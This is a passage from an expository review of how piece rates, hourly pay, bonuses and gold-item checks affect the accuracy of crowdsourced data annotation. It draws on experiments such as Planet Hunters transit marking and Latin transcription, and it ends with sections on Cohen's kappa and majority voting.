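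The pieceworkers' defect rate on the first day was also about a fourteenth of the hourly workers', but the difference could easily be due entirely to the jobs they did rather than how they were paid. The researchers did not assign the usual pay at random. Each factory had chosen it to suit its main products, typically piece rates for things that one person makes alone and hourly wages for things that a team or a production line makes. The researchers picked simple supporting jobs, and managers told them that the two groups of workers should not differ in any basic way, but the jobs themselves differed. Of the 62 pieceworkers, 52 were wedging components into clock modules at a single factory, one every six or seven seconds. There may be few ways to get that wrong, whereas packing a GPS attachment or assembling an alarm may involve several steps to get right.

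An annotation company that pays by the hour, checks few labels and introduces a bonus for speed would resemble the three firms on hourly wages, and should expect some loss of quality. Annotators who have been paid by the item from the start are more like the clock workers before the bonus. Measuring how piece rates had affected those workers would have required moving a random half of them to an hourly wage for several months and secretly inspecting the work of both groups.

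## Annotators paid by the task, the hour or the mark

In *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned annotators on Mechanical Turk to a piece rate for each item, a piece rate for each mark on an item, or a time rate. They checked the annotators' work against known answers, and the results did not affect pay.

### Looking for planets in starlight

The task came from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search Kepler space telescope data for planets around other stars. In a transit, a planet passes in front of its star and blocks a little of the light, about 1% for a planet like Jupiter and a star like the Sun. This causes a dip in the light curve, a graph of the star's brightness over time. The Mechanical Turk workers saw curves of 1,600 points covering about 35 days and drew a box around each dip that looked like a transit.

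Nobody can be sure which dips in real data are caused by planets, so the researchers used 250 curves to which the Planet Hunters team had added up to six artificial transits each, and 750 curves with no known transits. They graded difficulty by dividing the noise in a curve by the depth of the dip. At 0.2 the dip is five times as deep as the noise and easy to see, while at 1.0 it is only as deep as the noise and can be hard to tell apart from it.

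A box was correct if its centre lay within a transit. Precision is the share of a worker's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of transits the worker finds. Suppose a curve has four transits and a worker draws five boxes, three of them correct. Precision is 3/5, or 60%, and recall is 3/4, or 75%. Three more boxes in the wrong places would leave recall at 75% but lower precision to 3/8, or 37.5%. A worker who draws only one box, around the most obvious transit, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%.

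No scheme paid for accuracy, but the researchers imposed limits to stop the worst abuses. Workers had to spend at least five seconds on each curve and could draw at most eight boxes on it. The session ended after three minutes of inactivity, after an hour, or after 200 curves.

These limits still left plenty of room for shortcuts. In the main experiment, a worker paid 3.31 cents per curve could have earned almost $24 an hour by skimming each one for five seconds. A worker paid 1.97 cents per mark could have earned about $28 an hour by drawing eight boxes every 20 seconds. A worker paid 8 cents a minute could have lingered, moving the mouse now and then.

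Few workers went nearly that far. Mao and colleagues had expected restraint, because Mechanical Turk workers with many rejected tasks lose access to better-paid ones. They also expected a subtler bias. When a dip is ambiguous, a worker paid by the mark may honestly "see" a transit that a worker paid by the curve would pass over.

### Speed and accuracy under each scheme

In a pilot, the researchers set the piece rates so that people who worked like the Planet Hunters volunteers would earn $4.80 an hour. But the paid workers worked much faster. Those paid by the curve averaged $8.06 an hour and those paid by the mark $10.99, and word of the pay spread on workers' forums. The researchers then lowered both piece rates and recruited 356 new workers, who annotated more than 17,000 curves.

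| | Paid per mark | Paid per curve | Paid by time | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hourly earnings | $4.80 | $5.58 | $4.80 | – |
| Seconds per curve | 28 | 21 | 35 | 50 |
| Marks per curve | 1.90 | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Precision | 63.5% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Recall | 48.5% | 45.4% | 49.7% | 51.8% |
| Curves per session | 39 | 61 | 46 | – |
| Median session | 9 min | 15 min | 18 min | – |
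| Time inactive | 10.1% | 9.7% | 14.9% | – |

Workers paid by time took 62% longer on each curve than those paid by the curve, and had higher precision and recall. They were also inactive for slightly longer, but without the inactive time they still spent about 29 seconds per curve, against 19 for the other group, so most of the extra time seems to have gone into the work. The volunteers are harder to compare because they used a different interface and their 50 seconds may include answering additional questions.

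Workers paid by the mark drew 41% more boxes than those paid by time, but found a slightly smaller share of the transits. Their precision was significantly lower at every level of difficulty except the hardest.

The precision figures probably understate this over-marking, because they seem to cover only the curves with planted transits. Those curves made up a quarter of the set and had at most six transits each, so the whole set averaged at most 1.5 transits per curve. Workers paid by the mark found 48.5% of the transits, or at most about 0.73 per curve, but drew 1.90 marks per curve. Unless they often boxed the same transit twice, at most 38% of all their marks were correct. The same calculation gives at most 55% for workers paid by time.

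Over-marking helped on the hardest curves, where the volunteers and the workers paid by the mark had the best recall and the workers paid by the curve had by far the worst. If astronomers recheck every mark, a false one wastes a little of their time, but a missed planet may go undiscovered. A developer who trains a model directly on the marks would tolerate fewer false ones.

Paying by the curve was also cheaper, at 3.3 cents per curve against 4.6 cents for time pay, so a client could buy seven readings for the price of five. The extra readings would recover some missed transits if different workers missed different ones, but they would help less with faint dips that nearly everyone in a hurry overlooks.

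The size of the difference in speed is uncertain. Workers paid by time earned 8 cents a minute in both rounds, but they took 27 seconds per curve in the pilot and 35 in the main experiment. In the pilot they were only 10% slower than workers paid by the curve. They were slower in both rounds, but the 62% difference in the main experiment may depend a good deal on who happened to take part.

### Why workers stopped

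Workers could stop whenever they liked, and had to say why in a short survey. Many had been interrupted, had other commitments or had reached the session limit. Very few mentioned a target for earnings or time. A substantial number stopped because they were worried about the quality of their work. One wrote, "I wasn't sure if I was doing a good job or not."

Some of these workers feared rejection, and others seem to have cared about giving the client good data. Both motives help explain why the shortcuts were so mild, but only the second would remain if workers learned that a client never rejected anything. Mao and colleagues accept that some of the same people might do poor work for a client with low standards.

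### Photographs with one face or fourteen

A fixed price per item creates a further problem when some items need much more work than others. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw a box around every face in 140 photographs. Ten of the photographs had one face, ten had two, and so on up to 14.

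The researchers' score for each face was the area shared by the worker's box and the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the worker's is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 9,000 pixels and cover 11,000, for a score of 82. A missed face scores zero, so a worker who scores 90 on three faces and misses a fourth averages 67.5. A box around something that is not a face doesn't lower the average, so the score doesn't measure over-marking.

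Under flat pay, workers earned 16 cents for any photograph with up to seven faces and 44 cents for any with eight or more. They earned 16 cents per box on a photograph with one face, but only about 2.3 cents per box on one with seven. As the number of faces rose, the overlap score and the share of faces found fell, and workers spent less time on each face. This pattern is consistent with skimming, since an annotator who boxed nine of 14 faces earned the same 44 cents as one who boxed them all.

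Pay may not be the only cause. Small faces are harder to box accurately, and crowded photographs probably have more of them. Under every other arrangement the researchers tried, scores also fell as the number of faces rose.

Hettiachchi and colleagues tried two ways of paying by workload. One set the price of each photograph in advance at 4 cents per face, so a photograph with 14 faces paid 56 cents. The other paid 4 cents at first and promised a later bonus to bring the total to 4 cents for each correctly marked face.

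| Arrangement | Average overlap score | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay in two bands | 73.7 | 183 |
| Price set in advance by number of faces | 69.1 | 227 |
| Low base pay and a later bonus per correct face | 59.5 | 243 |
| Regular test photographs with answers shown | 75.5 | 168 |
| Improved version of these tests | 79.3 | 168 |

Both forms of workload pay scored significantly lower than flat pay. Setting the price in advance may be fairer, but it gives workers no reason to find every face, since they earn 56 cents whether they box nine faces or 14. Mechanical Turk also lists tasks with different prices separately, and workers chose the crowded, better-paid photographs first.

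The low score under the bonus is more surprising, because the bonus rewarded each correct box. Hettiachchi and colleagues attribute it to the low initial price, arguing that workers were unwilling to make extra effort without guaranteed payment. In the multitask model a worker knows what each unit of quality will earn, but these workers had to trust a stranger to pay the bonus.

Dividing the work into smaller pieces did not help either. When photographs were split into tasks with at most three faces, the score was 67.5 if the researchers marked the faces' positions and 71.7 if other workers did. Having several workers improve the same photograph's annotations in turn gave the lowest score, 55.6, perhaps because some mistook the job for a quick check.

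These comparisons are less certain than the significance tests suggest. Only 24 people worked under flat pay, each arrangement used a different group of workers, and people chose how many photographs to do. The tests count pieces of work rather than people, so a few careless workers who did a lot could explain a gap like the one between 69.1 and 73.7. The study gives no sign that workload pay improves quality, and only weak evidence that it harms quality.

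### Showing workers the right answers

Hettiachchi and colleagues also mixed gold items into the work, but revealed each one as soon as the worker submitted it. The screen showed the correct boxes next to the worker's own, along with the number of missed faces and misplaced boxes. Workers saw roughly one gold item for every four ordinary photographs, and the researchers warned them that poor results could exclude them from future tasks.

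This raised the overlap score from 73.7 to 75.5. Replacing the warning with a bonus worth half the usual price gave 74.7, which was not significantly different from the score with the warning. Extra pay for accuracy also seems to have had little effect in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which annotators checked values that an AI had suggested. The extra pay may have seemed out of reach, since only the best 10% could earn it, or the annotators may already have been doing their best.

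The improved version of the visible tests raised the score to 79.3, with most of the gain on crowded photographs. It tested new workers often and established ones rarely, displayed a running accuracy score, and offered bonuses at two levels. Workers who failed a test got another one immediately, and those who failed three in a row with a low average could not do any more photographs. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing poor workers rather than improving them, as with Taylor's dismissals at Fitchburg.

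Workers who saw the answers also spent less time on each photograph than those on either form of workload pay, yet scored higher. A manager who judged care by time on task would have ranked the lower-scoring groups above them.

### Hourly and per-item pay in recent projects

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how to measure agreement, recommends that clients set fair hourly rates from observed completion times and put accuracy before throughput. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) describes a project that paid by the hour because the researchers thought the work varied too much for a fixed price. Its annotators checked pairs of scientific paper reviews for contradictions, which took 30 to 40 minutes per pair. The researchers also capped the working day at six hours to limit fatigue.

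Some projects still pay per item. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a set of exam questions in many languages, offered contributors 50 cents per question for 300 to 500 questions and 60 cents for 501 to 800. If the higher rate applies to the whole batch, the 501st question raises the total from $250 to $300.60, a jump like the one for Taylor's tenth forging. Someone with 480 good questions would then have a strong reason to add 21 more, whatever their quality.

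Hourly pay doesn't reward accuracy by itself. Between March 2020 and April 2021 Remotasks, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, offered annotators in Venezuela a minimum hourly wage plus bonuses. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro found that the criteria for the bonuses were unclear and that the platform capped paid hours. An annotator who can't tell what earns a bonus has little reason to change how they work.

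Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, compared piece rates with fixed pay among 3,030 workers on the online platform Prolific, who spent five minutes typing out handwritten text. Most could choose between 3 cents per correct sentence and a fixed payment, and Herbst varied the size of the fixed payment at random. More people chose the fixed payment when it was larger, which allowed Herbst to separate the effect of the pay scheme from the tendency of slower typists to prefer a fixed sum.

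Fixed pay lowered output by about 6.4%, much less than the difference of roughly 20% among the windscreen fitters and tree planters. A five-minute task leaves little time to slack off, and Prolific's clients can reject bad work. The estimate counts every completed sentence, right or wrong, so it measures speed rather than accuracy. On average, workers completed 22 sentences and got about 18 right. The piece rate covered only correct sentences, so pieceworkers lost money by making mistakes. Other experiments with transcribers have found no loss of accuracy under piece rates.

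*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes a year-long IBM project in which pay per item was more visibly linked to quality. Annotators held conversations with a chatbot that answered from a collection of documents, then corrected its answers and checked the passages it had used. Seven IBM annotators earned an hourly wage, while 40 at an outside firm earned a sum for each accepted conversation.

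| | Paid by the hour (IBM) | Paid per accepted conversation (outside firm) |
|---|---|---|
| Time per conversation | 60–75 minutes | 30–45 minutes |
| Questions per conversation | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Answers edited | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Accepted at final review | 87% | 69% |

The outside firm had already rejected 309 of its annotators' 800 conversations, so the 69% covers only work that had passed one check. The time per question was similar, at about 8 to 10 minutes for the IBM annotators and 7 to 11 for the outside annotators, who seem to have saved time mainly by keeping conversations short. Pay per item gives annotators a reason to make each item small when they can decide its size.

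But pay is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In the pilot, the outside annotators' conversations were slightly longer than the IBM group's, at 4.0 questions against 3.7. The difference appeared after Rosenthal and colleagues asked both groups for harder conversations. The researchers explained what they wanted to the IBM annotators in meetings and messages, but could reach the outside annotators only through an intermediary. The IBM annotators were also more experienced, and they did the final review themselves, including of their own group's work.

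## Transcribers who kept their accuracy under piece rates

The best evidence against the prediction that piece rates reduce accuracy comes from *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* (2019). Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues gave about 2,700 Mechanical Turk workers a short job typing out Latin text and paid some of them by the piece. The pieceworkers produced more, and their accuracy barely changed, even though they were paid for every fragment they submitted, right or wrong.

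### Ten minutes of old Latin

Each fragment was about 50 characters long and appeared as a picture, so workers could not copy and paste it. The historic typeface made some letters hard to read. The job lasted ten minutes and paid everyone $2. A third of the workers earned nothing more, a third earned an extra 1 cent per fragment, and a third earned an extra 5 cents per fragment.

Before starting, some workers also read a message praising their record on the platform, and others read a request to submit at least 25 fragments. Each combination of pay and message had about 300 workers.

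The researchers measured accuracy by counting the fewest single-character changes needed to turn the typed fragment into the correct one, then dividing by the length of the longer of the two. One wrong letter in 50 gives an error score of 2%. Workers could type a question mark for a letter they couldn't read, and this did not count as an error.

| Message | No piece rate | 1 cent a fragment | 5 cents a fragment |
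|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 fragments, 1.7% errors | 24.2, 1.6% | 24.5, 2.1% |
| Praise | 21.2, 1.9% | 22.9, 1.7% | 23.2, 1.7% |
| Request for 25 | 23.1, 1.5% | 23.7, 1.7% | 23.2, 1.7% |

The error scores in the table come from rounded estimates, so they could be off by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. Across all three messages, both piece rates raised output by about 6%, from 22.2 fragments to 23.6. The average error score stayed near 1.8%, or slightly less than one wrong character per fragment.

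Workers also rarely took shortcuts that would have earned them more. Someone who typed a few random letters for each picture could have finished all 80 available fragments and earned a bonus of $4 at the higher rate, instead of about $1.20. Random letters would give an error score above 90%, and the average score was 1.8%, so at most about one fragment in 50 can have been random letters. The question mark was another shortcut, and the average worker used it about once every two sessions.

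In one cell of the table, errors were higher under a piece rate, most likely by chance. Among workers who read no message, the error score was about 2.1% at 5 cents a fragment and 1.7% with no piece rate. The difference was not statistically significant, and errors did not rise at 1 cent, where output rose almost as much.

The experiment could still have missed a modest loss of quality. Across all the messages, the 5-cent rate raised the error score by an estimated 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way. Hong and colleagues found that among hourly workers in the Fujian factories, each extra 1% of output came with about 1.7% more defects. At that ratio, typing 6% more would raise the error score from 1.8% to about 2.0%, an increase within the experiment's margin of error. The results do rule out a doubling of errors.

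The rise in output was small partly because the instructions asked everyone, including workers with no piece rate, to complete as many fragments as possible. Most people were probably already typing close to their top speed, which would also explain why 5 cents worked no better than 1 cent.

### Fast typists and faster typing

Among the pieceworkers, those who submitted more fragments made slightly fewer errors, but speed accounted for only about 2% of the variation in error scores. This link doesn't show what happens when one person speeds up, because good typists tend to be both fast and accurate, as in this invented example.

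| | No piece rate | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slow typist | 20 fragments, 2.0% errors | 22 fragments, 2.2% errors |
| Fast typist | 30 fragments, 1.5% errors | 33 fragments, 1.7% errors |

The fast typist makes fewer errors under both schemes, yet the piece rate makes both typists less accurate.

The published version of the study, *How (not) to motivate online workers* (2021), separates the two effects. The researchers assigned pay and messages at random, so the resulting changes in output were unrelated to typing ability. Across workers in general, completing an additional 1% of the 80 fragments was associated with an error rate 0.036 percentage points lower. When the researchers used only the changes in output due to pay and messages, the estimate was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. Typing faster for money therefore had no detectable effect on accuracy,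 but the estimate is imprecise because pay and messages changed output by only a fragment or two.

In a second experiment, more elaborate motivational messages also left quality unchanged. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of pay schemes over a longer job or with workers of all reputations. Herbst's later typing experiment is no substitute, because it paid only for correct sentences.

### A promise not to check

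The typists may have feared that a client who found mistakes would refuse to pay. Fest and colleagues therefore recruited another 400 workers, all on piece rates, and told them that nobody would check for typing errors before paying the bonus. They also promised automatic approval, so mistakes could not damage a worker's record. These workers' error scores were about 0.1 percentage points higher than those of similar pieceworkers in the main experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

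This follow-up had no group without a piece rate, so it could not compare pay schemes directly. But in the main experiment, the researchers had promised automatic approval to some workers under each pay scheme. They report that the promise made no difference there either.

A similar promise did lower quality in a different task. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, to which the researchers had added 20 spelling mistakes. The job paid 50 cents, and some workers read that they would get this as long as they found at least one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those who read this found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average than the others.

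Ho and colleagues explain this with a model in which workers guess how good their work must be. A worker chooses the quality *q* that maximizes

*p* × Pr(approval | *q*) + *b* × Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*),

where *p* is the basic payment, *b* is any bonus, *c* is the cost of the effort, and the probabilities are the worker's own guesses.

Suppose a proofreader thinks that skimming gives an 80% chance of approval and careful reading a 95% chance, and that careful reading takes 10 cents' worth of extra effort. At a payment of 50 cents, careful reading adds 15% of 50, or 7.5 cents, to the expected payment, so the proofreader skims. At $1.50 it adds 22.5 cents, so the proofreader reads carefully. If the client guarantees payment, careful reading adds nothing and the proofreader skims.

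The guarantee may also have led workers to think that the client wanted very little, because it set a single mistake as enough. Even so, the contrast with the typists suggests that the task matters a great deal.

### More pay and pay for accuracy

In several other experiments on Mechanical Turk, higher pay did not change quality much in either direction. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported in 2009 that higher pay led people to do more tasks but not better ones. Workers who earned more also thought their work deserved more, which may be why the extra money did not motivate them to take more care. Mason and Watts also got better work for less money by paying for a quota than by paying an equivalent piece rate.

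This supports the typists' results less than it first appears to, because Mason and Watts's workers could produce more by working longer, without doing any single task faster. An annotator who labels 60 photographs instead of 40 at the same pace has no need to work less carefully, though tiredness may eventually affect accuracy.

Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011), in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, also found that higher pay did not improve accuracy. Presenting the work as a way to help others did improve it, which suggests that some workers can take more care than they do, but that higher pay doesn't lead them to.

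Ho and colleagues, by contrast, found that paying proofreaders an extra $1 unconditionally led them to find 1.3 more mistakes, as the example predicts. They suggest that earlier studies missed this effect because the tasks were easy or the instructions made clear what the client expected. In either case, workers would have had less reason to wonder whether their work was good enough.

They also paid directly for accuracy, offering a $1 bonus in four different tasks.

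| Task | Standard for the bonus | Effect on accuracy | Link between time spent and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 75% of the mistakes other workers found | 1.3 more mistakes found | 0.42 more mistakes per extra minute |
| Comparing 20 pairs of pictures | 80% of pairs right | Significant improvement | 0.17 more correct pairs per extra minute |
| Transcribing handwriting | 90% of words right | No significant change from 95.2% | None found |
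| Transcribing accented speech | 80%, 85% or 90% of words right | No significant change from 75.4% | None found |

The proofreading bonus worked about as well as giving everyone an extra $1, but cost the researchers an average of 97 cents per worker in total instead of $1.50. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect. Workers found 1.9 more mistakes when the bonus required 25% of the mistakes others had found than when it required five, although both targets came to five of the 20 mistakes. They didn't know how many mistakes there were, so those with the percentage target may have aimed higher to be safe.

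Ho and colleagues conclude that paying for accuracy helps when a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people can do it better by trying harder. They advise clients to run a small trial at a fixed price and see whether workers who take longer do better. Such a trial is cheap, but it compares different people, as the comparison of fast and slow typists does. A slow reader may take longer without being more careful, which would hide the benefit of extra effort.

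Recorded time can also be misleading. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers what they did when a client set a minimum time for a task. About 42% of those surveyed said they spent the extra time on other things.

### Why the typists stayed careful

Fear of rejection affects workers on Mechanical Turk. Fest and colleagues accepted only workers with at least 500 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98%. A worker with 500 approvals and ten rejections just qualifies. One more rejection lowers the rate to 97.8%, and the worker then needs 39 consecutive approvals to return to 98%. Workers in Huang and colleagues' survey were very concerned about their approval rates for this reason. But fear can't explain much of the typists' accuracy if they believed the promise of automatic approval, and the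 proofreaders' response suggests that workers tend to believe such promises.

A better explanation is that copying text involves little trade-off between speed and care. The correct answer is on the screen, and someone who can read a letter gains almost nothing by typing a different one. In the handwriting task, which resembled the Latin one, neither extra time nor a bonus for accuracy clearly helped. In the multitask model, such a small trade-off means *k* is close to zero.

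That explains why the typists didn't become slightly more careless, but not why so few typed rubbish. Typing random letters is much faster than transcribing Latin, and in the follow-up it would have earned the full bonus at no risk. Fest and colleagues suggest that online workers take some pride in doing a decent job. Habit could have the same effect, since people who have completed hundreds of tasks to a client's satisfaction may not reconsider how to behave in every ten-minute job. The 98% requirement also excluded many of the people most likely to cheat. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

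Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control?*, offer some evidence that workers can do decent work without being screened by reputation. They hired 693 American workers without setting a minimum approval rate and paid them $1 to record five facts about each of 20 pictures of lacrosse matches. Payment was automatic, even for a worker who marked every picture as unreadable. In a second set of 20 pictures on the same terms, workers still got about 13 right on average.

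For that second set, the researchers told about half the workers that they would earn nothing if they marked more than eight pictures as unreadable. These workers skipped fewer readable pictures, as intended, but made 16.8% more errors on the pictures they transcribed. Overall, they got 5.5% fewer pictures right than they would have without the rule. The loss was 8.7% among those who had spent longest on the first set, and 20.5% on the hardest pictures. The workers improved on what the client counted but did worse elsewhere, even though they were not paid a piece rate. Herz and Zihlmann deliberately made the rule easy to evade, so a better check might have done more good than harm. Still, a client who relies on workers' goodwill can lose some of it by adding a crude check.

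Goodwill may also fade. Workers whose terms did not change got 0.8 fewer pictures right in the second set than in the first. The second set had different pictures and may have been harder. Still, effort has little time to decline in a ten-minute typing job.

Ordinary piecework can also pressure workers to compete for tasks, which the Latin job did not do because nobody could take another worker's fragments. One worker told Huang and colleagues that very high pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take the rest.

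The typists' results apply best to annotation that resembles copying, such as reading house numbers from photographs. Looking for a half-hidden cyclist is more like proofreading, because another look may find something missed the first time. Searching for planets in starlight is similar, and workers paid per light curve did it less accurately than those paid by time. Ho and colleagues never paid their proofreaders by the page, so they did not test whether a piece rate would make proofreaders miss more mistakes.

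## Agreement scores and test items as measures of label quality

An annotator can score well on test items with known answers, and on agreement with other annotators, and still label badly. Many annotation clients would cite these scores in reply to Hart's argument about piecework, which applies where quality is harder to measure than quantity. The reply is fair, because their software can score every annotator on both measures, and a careless annotator then risks losing pay or work, much as Safelite's fitters risked having to buy a new windscreen.

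### The chance of passing a gold test

Suppose a client drops anyone who gets even one of ten gold items wrong. An annotator who mislabels 10% of items has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of getting all ten right and so passing. The test also fails people the client would want to keep, since a careful annotator who mislabels only 2% of items has an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong.

A longer test that forgives an occasional mistake does better on both counts.

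| Items the annotator gets wrong | Chance of ten right out of ten | Chance of at most two mistakes in fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 92% |
| 10% | 35% | 11% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% |

Gold items are expensive, because someone has to establish the right answers and the client pays for labels it already has. Hettiachchi and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from earlier research on numerical estimates, such as guessing the price of a product. It sets the number of gold items at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Under this rule, an annotator would have to label 2,500 items to see 50 gold ones, and many crowd workers leave long before that.

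Gold items also tend to be too easy, because a client needs items whose answers nobody will dispute, and those are usually the obvious ones. Suppose an annotator is right on 98% of easy photographs and 60% of hard ones, and a quarter of the photographs are hard. Overall accuracy is 88.5%. On a test of ten gold items with the same mix, the annotator answers all ten correctly 29% of the time. If the gold items are all easy, that rises to 82%. Hurrying probably reduces accuracy most on hard photographs, such as those with a half-hidden cyclist, which the easy test leaves out.

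### Gold items that annotators can recognise

Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that when a client has only a small pool of gold items, the items repeat and workers flag them. Suppose one item in ten comes from a pool of fifty. After 500 items an annotator has seen the whole pool, and from then on any familiar item must be gold. An annotator who is 98% accurate when careful and 70% accurate when clicking through can now be careful only with the familiar items. The client sees a score of 98%, but accuracy across all the work is about 73%. Taylor's foreman was less exposed to this problem because he made up new test lots every few days.

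Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied gold items as part of an annotator's contract. They argue that gold items must have answers that are known with certainty and must look like the ordinary work, or annotators will put effort only into the gold items. To test this, they asked 90 people on Prolific to pick the safer of two chatbot answers in nine comparisons. Two of the comparisons were gold, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half of the participants saw gold items that looked like all the others, while the other 45 saw the same two items with a line identifying them as attention checks and giving the answer to select.

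| | Accuracy on the other seven, passed | Accuracy on the other seven, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Gold items marked as checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised items separated careful annotators from careless ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. With so few people and only seven comparisons each, the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. The result also doesn't show that disguised gold made anyone more careful. Like the typists copying Latin, the annotators who followed the marked instructions mostly did decent work where nothing obvious depended on it. They could be fairly sure of their bonus, and they still got 90% of the other comparisons right.

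The ordinary comparisons in this experiment were also easy. Liu and colleagues used a reward model, a program trained to predict which answer people will prefer, and chose as gold items the comparisons it predicted with the most confidence. They then chose the seven ordinary comparisons from those that another reward model predicted with more than 90% confidence. This let them measure accuracy, but it excluded the close comparisons that make up much of real preference work.

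Liu and colleagues' mathematical model suggests a further problem with bonuses that depend on a pass mark. An annotator who is sure of passing can ease off until the score is only just good enough, where luck matters again. Extra gold items would soon make the verdict almost certain if effort stayed fixed, but because annotators can adjust it, the client's loss from being unable to see effort directly shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold items. If pay rises steadily with the gold score instead, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Going from 25 gold items to 100 would cut the loss by about 58% with a pass mark and 75% with proportional pay. The researchers add that a pass mark gives the client clearer control over annotators' effort, so it may still be the more practical choice.

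### When no answer is certain

Most comparisons between two decent chatbot answers have no known correct choice that a client could use to test annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates that having an expert rate the same comparisons would reveal little about an annotator's work. Suppose a careful annotator and a careful expert each have a 70% chance of preferring answer A. They would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the annotator flipped a coin on a fifth of the items, agreement would fall only to about 56%. On three of the four real preference datasets the paper examines, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 items to judge one annotator with reasonable confidence. An annotator might produce 1,000 a week, so the client might as well hire the expert to do the rating.

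The alternative it proposes is to show annotators some comparisons twice and see whether they give the same answer. The chance that they do is

½ + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2,

where *η* is the share of items the annotator treats with care and *δ* measures how often a careful annotator has a change of mind. With *δ* at 0.1, someone who is always careful repeats their answer 95% of the time, and someone who is careful on four items in five repeats it 86% of the time. That gap of nine points is much easier to detect than the two points in the comparison with an expert.

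The formula assumes that careless annotators answer at random, which repeated items can detect. But a hurried person is more likely to use a simple rule, such as always picking the longer answer. An annotator who does this makes the same choice each time an item is repeated, without reading either answer.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Agreement scores need no known answers, but the plain percentage of matching labels can mislead when one label is much more common. A common correction for chance matches is Cohen's kappa:

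*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose ten of 100 photographs contain a cyclist, and a careful annotator labels all 100 correctly. A colleague who answers "no" every time agrees with the careful annotator on 90 of them. The careful annotator answers "no" 90% of the time and the colleague 100% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

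| What the colleague does | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Finds five of the ten cyclists | 95% | 86% | 0.64 |
| Finds nine and reports one who isn't there | 98% | 82% | 0.89 |

Kappa identifies an annotator who does no work, but intermediate values are harder to interpret. The colleague who misses half the cyclists has a kappa of 0.64. In *RideWay* (2026), a test of how efficiently AI agents complete tasks, two annotators who judged the same 23 pairs had a similar kappa of 0.66. They agreed on only 78% of the pairs, but the agreement expected by chance was about 37%. Similar kappas can therefore go with very different rates of disagreement, so a client cannot use a minimum kappa to set a maximum error rate.

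Kappa also doesn't correct for mistakes that annotators share. If both annotators skim and overlook the same five cyclists, they agree on every photograph and their kappa is 1.

### Majority voting

Shared mistakes matter even more when the client combines labels. A common method is to give each item to several annotators and keep the most popular answer. Suppose five annotators are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

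10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

If each is right only 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

The best defence of fast, cheap labels is probably that several of them can be combined by majority vote. A client could pay one careful person to spend a minute on an item and be right 90% of the time. For the same minute of work, five hurried people could spend 12 seconds each. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Piece rates would then have improved the dataset even though they made each person's work less accurate. But if hurrying lowers accuracy to 70%, the majority will be right only 84% of the time, and the client would do better to pay the careful person.

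Voting helps much less when annotators go wrong on the same items. Suppose five annotators are each 95% accurate on three-quarters of the items but only 35% accurate on the rest, because the same shortcut leads most of them to the same wrong answer. Their average accuracy is still 80%. The majority is right on nearly all the easy items but only 24% of the hard ones, or 81% overall, so the client has paid for five labels per item to gain one percentage point over a single label. An annotator who takes the time to get a hard item right is usually outvoted, and may get a lower agreement score for it.

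Piece rates seem likely to produce this sort of error, since they give everyone the same reason to skip the same slow step. Some direct evidence of shared shortcuts comes from work in which people check labels suggested by an AI. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that annotators were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they had to supply the right value as well as flag the mistake. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 research papers on annotation, concludes that workers are much more willing to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of rejecting it. If five people approve the same wrong suggestion, the client sees unanimous agreement.

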